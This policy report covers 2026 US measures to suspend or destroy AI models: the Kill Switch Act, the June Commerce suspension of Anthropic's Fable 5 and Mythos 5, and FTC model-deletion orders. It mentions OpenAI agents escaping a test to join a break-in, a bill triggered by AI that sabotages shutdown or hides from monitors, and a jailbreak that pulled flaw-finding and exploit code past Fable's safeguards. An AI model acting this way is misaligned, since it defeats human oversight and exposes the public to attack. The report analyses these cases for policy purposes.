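The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the government act only after something has gone wrong. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu called for "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by his office.

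Companies under the Kill Switch Act would have to keep the technical means to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after any of these incidents:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
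- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to comply as soon as practicable, tell its users and preserve the weights, so it cannot comply by deleting them. Officials would then check compliance through audits or inspections. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not respond within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

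The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The operator must also be offering it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new model would not be covered in its first year, because it would have had no revenue the year before. If it means all such systems together, an established company's new model would be covered from the day of release. Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions every year and could clarify this. A company that only publishes weights for download seems to fall outside the bill.

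The exclusion for tests is a more awkward gap, because an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast therefore questions whether the bill would cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The test arguably ended when the agents got out, but the bill should specify that a test ends at that point.

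The EU power and the two House bills compare as follows:

| | AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request that is "necessary and appropriate" | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Hearing before the order | Normally 10 working days to comment | A chance to respond, unless too urgent | None required |
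| Duration | No fixed limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No fixed limit |
| Court | EU courts | Federal district court, after a final order | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| Highest fine | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that gets a popular hosted model to give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, and nobody has used it yet. The Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model. Commerce could suspend it under the FRONTIER Act if it considered the risk imminent. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would probably have to wait, because a failed safeguard isn't a listed incident.

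The fines may not deter the largest companies. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the top daily fine would be about 7% of its daily revenue under the FRONTIER Act and 15% under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms would probably worry the company's executives more.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when pending bills expire. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and elected him to their House leadership.

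### Holding models back from release

The American AI Security Act would have the government examine a model before the public could use it. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Executive Order 14409 provides only for voluntary access.

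If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from an endless review, but an understaffed agency would let models through unchecked. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the development and new release of a whole class of models without a finding against any of them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release a new one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions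 could face up to 20 years in prison.

Models already on the market would apparently stay there, but their developers could not modify them. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a company that discovered a jailbreak during the pause could tighten its filters but not retrain the model to refuse. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly a future administration hired staff. An administration that disliked the law could prolong the pause or declare the department ready too early. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

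### Whether an official or a judge should decide

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set similar thresholds but differ mainly on whether an official or a judge may stop a model. The argument for an official is mostly speed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's simulated company network in less than a day, so even a week in court could allow serious harm if criminals had found a way to use such a model. The Commerce Department also has its own testing body, CAISI, whereas a judge would have to learn the subject from opposing experts.

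The argument for having a judge decide is that officials make mistakes and sometimes have other motives. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company in that position has an interest in keeping the decision away from the executive, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A judge has no stake in the dispute and must hear the developer's response and give reasons.

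The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is its treatment of the first 45 days. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, apparently no court would ever rule on whether the suspension had been justified. A suspension as long as the one in June would end well within the 45 days.

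A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, without first hearing the other side. But Commerce would need enough evidence on the first day to persuade the judge, and if it failed, the model would stay in use while officials ran more tests.

A law could let Commerce suspend a model immediately for seven days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, and a wrongly accused developer would lose a week instead of a month and a half. Seven days might be too short to retest a complicated model, but a judge could extend the suspension if Commerce showed what it still had to check.

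## The United States suspends two models in June 2026

In June 2026, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent a letter that took two of the world's most capable AI models out of use. Congress had passed no law on suspending dangerous models, so he relied on an export control law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order under which the government would examine such models only if their developers agreed.

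### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The scheme has four main parts:

- Officials develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
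- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the 30 days as running up to a model's public release, but under the order they run up to its release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have exclusive access.

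Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, had pushed for an order without licensing because he thought licences would let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour.

The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the agencies' other legal powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue to hold officials to the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the events of 12 June a "stark contradiction" of the order. They contradicted its spirit, but Commerce was using a power that the order had left unchanged.

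### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work under Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Most of what is known about the next three days comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its cloud provider, phoned officials on Thursday evening about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government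 called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks gave part of the government's account on X, writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. People close to Anthropic respond that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

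The evidence is much better from 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, when Lutnick's letter arrived. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

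A "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the letter covered many people living in the country and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern, and the next request, a minute later, returned an error (Willison, 2026). The worldwide recall of Fable had taken about four and a half hours.

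The shutdown also affected people who had never knowingly used Fable. The National Law Review (2026) warned businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for connections to either model. Businesses that switched to another model also had to check that their contracts and data rules allowed it. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

In principle, Americans could have kept their access. But according to an unnamed official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from the domestic market, which export law gave Lutnick no direct power to do.

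### How an export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, a private letter in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company at once, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce had used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. A chip exporter can apply for a licence for each foreign buyer, which is not realistic for a company with millions of anonymous users.

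The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power to impose interim controls.

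The letter relied on the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to India.

The weak point is the word "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who sends Fable a prompt gets back an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took a similar view of cloud software: remote use was not an export so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote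 Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Two arguments could help the government. One concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so Commerce could argue that access gradually gives away the technology. In reply, the Harvard essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

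In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument. He suggests that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the problem of "release", since users do receive the answers. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. A narrower notice about particular kinds of hacking advice would have been easier to defend and would have left Fable online for everything else.

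The choice of countries is also hard to defend. The rule on military intelligence names particular states, but the notice applied equally to Canadians. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little to strike down and the legal question unsettled.

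Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act the following month. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restriction lifted. It also asks whether Commerce followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for controls on emerging technology.

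Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the notice and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the notice "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

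Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Its safeguards should have stopped it from doing either.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

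Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but independent specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a defender would ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

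The government still had an argument that didn't depend on the particular flaws. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos, and Amazon had got past them in one place. Anthropic itself wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch. One narrow jailbreak is only slight evidence that a universal one is near, because testers find narrow ones in every model. Anthropic was therefore probably right that the same standard, applied to all developers, would stop nearly every release.

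An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none passed the bar set by Mythos. That claim is compatible with Anthropic's tests, because Mythos could be far more dangerous than its rivals even though this jailbreak did not reveal any of the difference.

Officials also gave several reasons for the suspension, and these implied different ways of ending it. Reuters reported the first in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter.

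| Reason for the suspension | Who gave it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries might get the models | Lutnick, in the letter | Better safeguards, or better checks on who the users are |
| Fable had a jailbreak | Sacks, in a public post | A repair by Anthropic |
| The government's own national security systems were not yet hardened | An unnamed official, to Axios | Work by the government |

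Anthropic could do nothing about the third reason. The first also fits the facts poorly, because the company was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios. Some reports added that a China-linked group might have been about to gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

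### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and sent it back to do more. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

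The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Since Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, the repair may have had more effect on which model answers than on what users can learn.

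Mythos came back first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos. Rozenshtein had warned that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

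Fable stayed off, although it was the safer version. This makes sense as a way to control who used the models, though not as a ranking of their danger. Commerce could review a list of 100 organisations, but not the general public. The annex worked as a simple user licence, but unlike a certificate earned by passing a test, it left Lutnick the right to change the list "at any time".

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

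- look for security risks in its models and deal with them without waiting to be asked;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second commitment went well beyond the jailbreak. By suspending two models, the government had gained a say in the release of future ones. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access, computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them.

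Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Some accounts say 18 June, possibly because the controls lasted 18 days. But Fable was still offline on 26 June, when the Associated Press described it as unavailable.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to give companies and governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because Moussouris described the questions as ordinary. The draft doesn't yet settle how to weigh a jailbreak that is easy to use but gives the user almost nothing new, which is roughly what the two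 sides argued about in June.

### GPT-5.6 and approved customers

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the day Mythos partly returned, but withheld them from the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked the company to begin with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". O'Brien put the group at about 20 customers.

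It is less certain who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve the customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it approved them one at a time. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or process behind them.

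OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI rated the restricted model below Critical for cybersecurity. In tests on two browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not assembled a complete attack by itself. The government acted by request, without a published legal order. OpenAI may have complied because it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 was still on hold on 3 July.

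### Gold Eagle

On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use the newest models, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the partners for their restricted programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, but the government would now have to approve the lists. The White House described participation as voluntary.

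Quartz (2026) calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse with a different job, coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order has the government "collaborate" with developers in choosing trusted partners, but gives the government no veto. If CNBC's sources are right, Gold Eagle goes further than the order that supposedly governs this area.

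Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may be free to refuse and still expect a letter from Commerce if it does. Kessler came close to confirming this in his testimony. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. Unlike the reports about Gold Eagle, this comes from a named official speaking on the record.

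The details of that route are secret. Officials went over the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. There is a case for classifying the benchmarks, because a list of the hacking tasks that most worry the NSA could help an attacker. It is harder to see why the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners should be secret. Because the framework is unpublished, a new company can't look up whether its model will need approval.

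### Britain's access

The notice of 12 June also applied to allied governments. The UK's AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but because it was a foreign body, Anthropic could not then give it either model without a licence. The exemption of 26 June was for US organisations, so on the wording of the letters AISI would have had to wait until 30 June. This interrupted outside scrutiny of the safeguards while the two sides were arguing about how good they were.

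Allies' future access remained uncertain after the United States lifted the controls. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for Glasswing's international partners, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign partners would get early access under the new framework. AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards switched off, so a foreign government body can still get unusually deep access to an American model. But AISI's access to Anthropic's models had depended on a letter that Commerce could send without consulting London, and the same is true of any future arrangement.

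According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. That reaction could weaken the sanction in the long run. The US government can cut off foreign users only while they depend on models that American companies host, and each suspension gives them a reason to switch to models whose weights they can keep.

### The objection to unchecked discretion

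The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects less to the June decision itself than to the government's discretion in making it. The executive can withdraw a model without publishing its reasons, meeting a fixed threshold or offering an appeal. Cato fears that a president could use national security as a pretext to punish a company for a chatbot he considers "too woke". It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, who has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

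The June case gives some support to this fear. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the suspension, but Rozenshtein notes that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the suspension as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This doesn't prove a political motive. Amazon's warning was real, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be unusual if the aim was to punish Anthropic. But without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was honest or vindictive.

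Legion did sue, so Cato overstates when it claims that a company has no way to take such a decision to court. Still, the public could read Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it, and Commerce lifted the controls less than eight days after the case began.

The sanction was crude, and more publicity would not have changed that. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies. An obvious one in this case was for Commerce to tell Anthropic to block all of Fable's cybersecurity work until it had repaired the classifier, while leaving the model available for everything else. Anthropic would probably have found that easier to accept than a demand to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes.

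## Orders to destroy a model

The June suspension left the weights of Fable and Mythos on Anthropic's servers, so the company could bring both models back once Commerce relented. An order to destroy the weights would have been irreversible once carried out. American regulators have issued such orders since 2019, but for much smaller models, and because the companies had built them from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion.

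The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, developed the practice of ordering companies to destroy models. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and does not mention AI.

### The FTC's orders

The earliest order, in November 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's final order gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any work product derived from them "in whole or in part", including "algorithms or equations", and to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from them.

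Cambridge Analytica was a poor test of the remedy. It had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC did reach settlements with Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive. The FTC's opinion in the main case notes that they too had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

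Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, was still in business when it settled in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had promised not to apply face recognition to users' photos unless they chose it, then switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

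- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete its face embeddings, which are strings of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to them.
- Also within 90 days, it had to destroy all "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

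Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to destroy the material and swear that it had done so. The FTC can demand further records, interview staff who agree, and send officials posing as customers. The order does not require an independent inspection of the company's computers.

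Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding if the user later consented, but such consent did not allow it to keep an existing model. It could still train a new face-recognition model on the photos of users who gave informed consent.

The FTC used the term "Affected Work Product" again in 2022, in a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected personal information from children as young as eight. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the companies allegedly failed to give the required notices and obtain verifiable parental consent. They had 30 days to delete the children's data unless a parent agreed to let them keep it. They had 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data and to send a sworn statement confirming this, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting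 Children's Personal Information* (2022). They also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because they had allegedly broken a specific law on children's privacy. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to an order against a dangerous system. Rite Aid used face recognition supplied by another company. The FTC (2025) alleged that the technology had led to false accusations of shoplifting, mostly against people of colour and some against children. The FTC's complaint of December 2023 concerned how Rite Aid had used an AI system, whereas the earlier cases concerned how companies had collected data.

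The final order, in February 2024, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition. According to Christina Lee's draft law-review article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Rite Aid also had to delete the data it had collected or used with the system and any models derived from that data, and ask third parties that had received the data to do the same. Lee points out that these models might not include the one that had misidentified customers. If the supplier had developed that model without Rite Aid's data, it could keep the model and sell it to another shop. The ban protected Rite Aid's customers from further false accusations, which the deletion alone would not have done.

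The FTC's summary of its technology cases also lists model-deletion orders against the antivirus company Avast, the education platform Edmodo, Amazon's Alexa and the doorbell-camera company Ring. Lee counts at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica. State attorneys general and private litigants have begun to ask courts for the same remedy, but judges have had few chances to rule on it. A company that settles with the FTC usually gives up its right to challenge the order, as Everalbum did.

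### Why unlawful data can cost a company its model

Disgorgement normally means handing over the profits of wrongdoing. If a company deletes unlawfully collected photos but keeps the model it trained on them, it keeps most of what it wanted from the photos. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2021), the FTC's position is that a company that did not comply from the start must forfeit the "fruits of its deception". Lee compares this to the criminal law rule that excludes evidence derived from an illegal search.

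According to Margot Kaminski's review in the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend thinks "disgorgement" is the wrong word for a deletion order. The difference matters because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) of its Act to make companies give up past profits. A deletion order takes no money and governs what a company does from now on, so a court could still grant the FTC one as an injunction. Copyright law provides a clearer basis, because it expressly lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

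### What would have to change for a dangerous model

If a developer collected all its data lawfully, it has no unlawful gain to give up, so the FTC would have to argue that supplying a dangerous model is itself "unfair". Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

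The present FTC has made this argument harder to win. In December 2024 the agency's outgoing majority approved an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews, because users could produce fake ones in bulk. It did not require Rytr to delete a model. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the agency's first action under the plan.

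The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* finds that, on the facts alleged, Rytr had not broken the law. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one, or that Rytr knew or should have known of it. The FTC adopted the view of its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024. He objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud", and said the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils and printers.

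The pencil comparison is much less persuasive for a model that can break into a company's network by itself. But the word "likely" in the statute would still cause difficulty. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year, which could easily justify action, yet a court might reasonably find that a 1% event is not likely. The developer could also point to the model's lawful users.

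A government that wanted to destroy such models would therefore need a new law. The Everalbum order provides a useful starting point, but most of its terms would have to change:

| | Everalbum order | Order against a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Deceptive use of personal data | A finding that the model is too dangerous for anyone to keep |
| What must go | Models trained on the app users' biometric data | The weights, all copies and any later model that inherits the dangerous ability |
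| Rebuilding | Allowed with users' consent | Forbidden, or allowed only under licence |
| Timing | 90 days to delete | Immediate suspension, then a hearing before deletion |
| Proof | The company's sworn statement | A sworn statement and an outside inspection |

Rebuilding is the most difficult of these. The FTC would still have achieved its purpose if Everalbum had trained an equally good model on the photos of willing users. But deleting a dangerous hacking model would only delay the danger if its developer trained it again on the same lawful data. To prevent that, the law would have to prohibit the ability itself, as ControlAI's proposal for a regulator with the power to delete systems would do.

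The Washington Legal Foundation asks whether the Everalbum order destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only one product made with them. If a model were destroyed because it was dangerous, a developer that kept its training code and data would have most of what it needed to make the model again. A developer that had obeyed every law would also have a stronger claim to compensation than Everalbum, because the government would be destroying its property to protect the public rather than to remove a dishonest gain.

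### When deletion fits the harm

Lee argues that algorithmic disgorgement is two remedies that work the same way. The data-based remedy destroys a model because of how a company made it. The use-based remedy applies when a model does harm, even if the company made it lawfully. It resembles a product recall, since a regulator can recall a car with bad brakes without proving that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

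Product recalls usually allow for measures milder than destruction. Kaminski describes Lee's account of the range, which runs from warning labels and minor repairs to an order that the seller stop production and offer refunds. The repair to Fable's safeguards was one of these milder measures. For a dangerous model, destruction should come last, after repair, restriction and withdrawal.

Deletion fits best when the model itself keeps causing the harm. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can stop a model from disclosing private information or reproducing images from its training data. Deletion also makes sense when most of the model's value comes from unlawful data, as it would for a face-recognition model trained mainly on photos of people who never agreed to that use.

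Destroying a model is a poor remedy when the unlawful data contributed very little to it. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's practice a "no bad bytes" rule, because its orders cover any model built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, however little was used. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a language model on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.5 billion of them (0.01%), roughly the text of 15,000 novels, came from unlawful sources. If every token contributed equally, the unlawful data would account for $10,000 of the cost, yet the developer would have to destroy the whole model.

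Tokens don't contribute equally to a model. A small collection of laboratory records could give it an ability that the rest of its training data could not. Wilf-Townsend would therefore have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, he would let them order deletion after weighing the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives. These include filtering the model's answers, training it further, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge without retraining the model from scratch.

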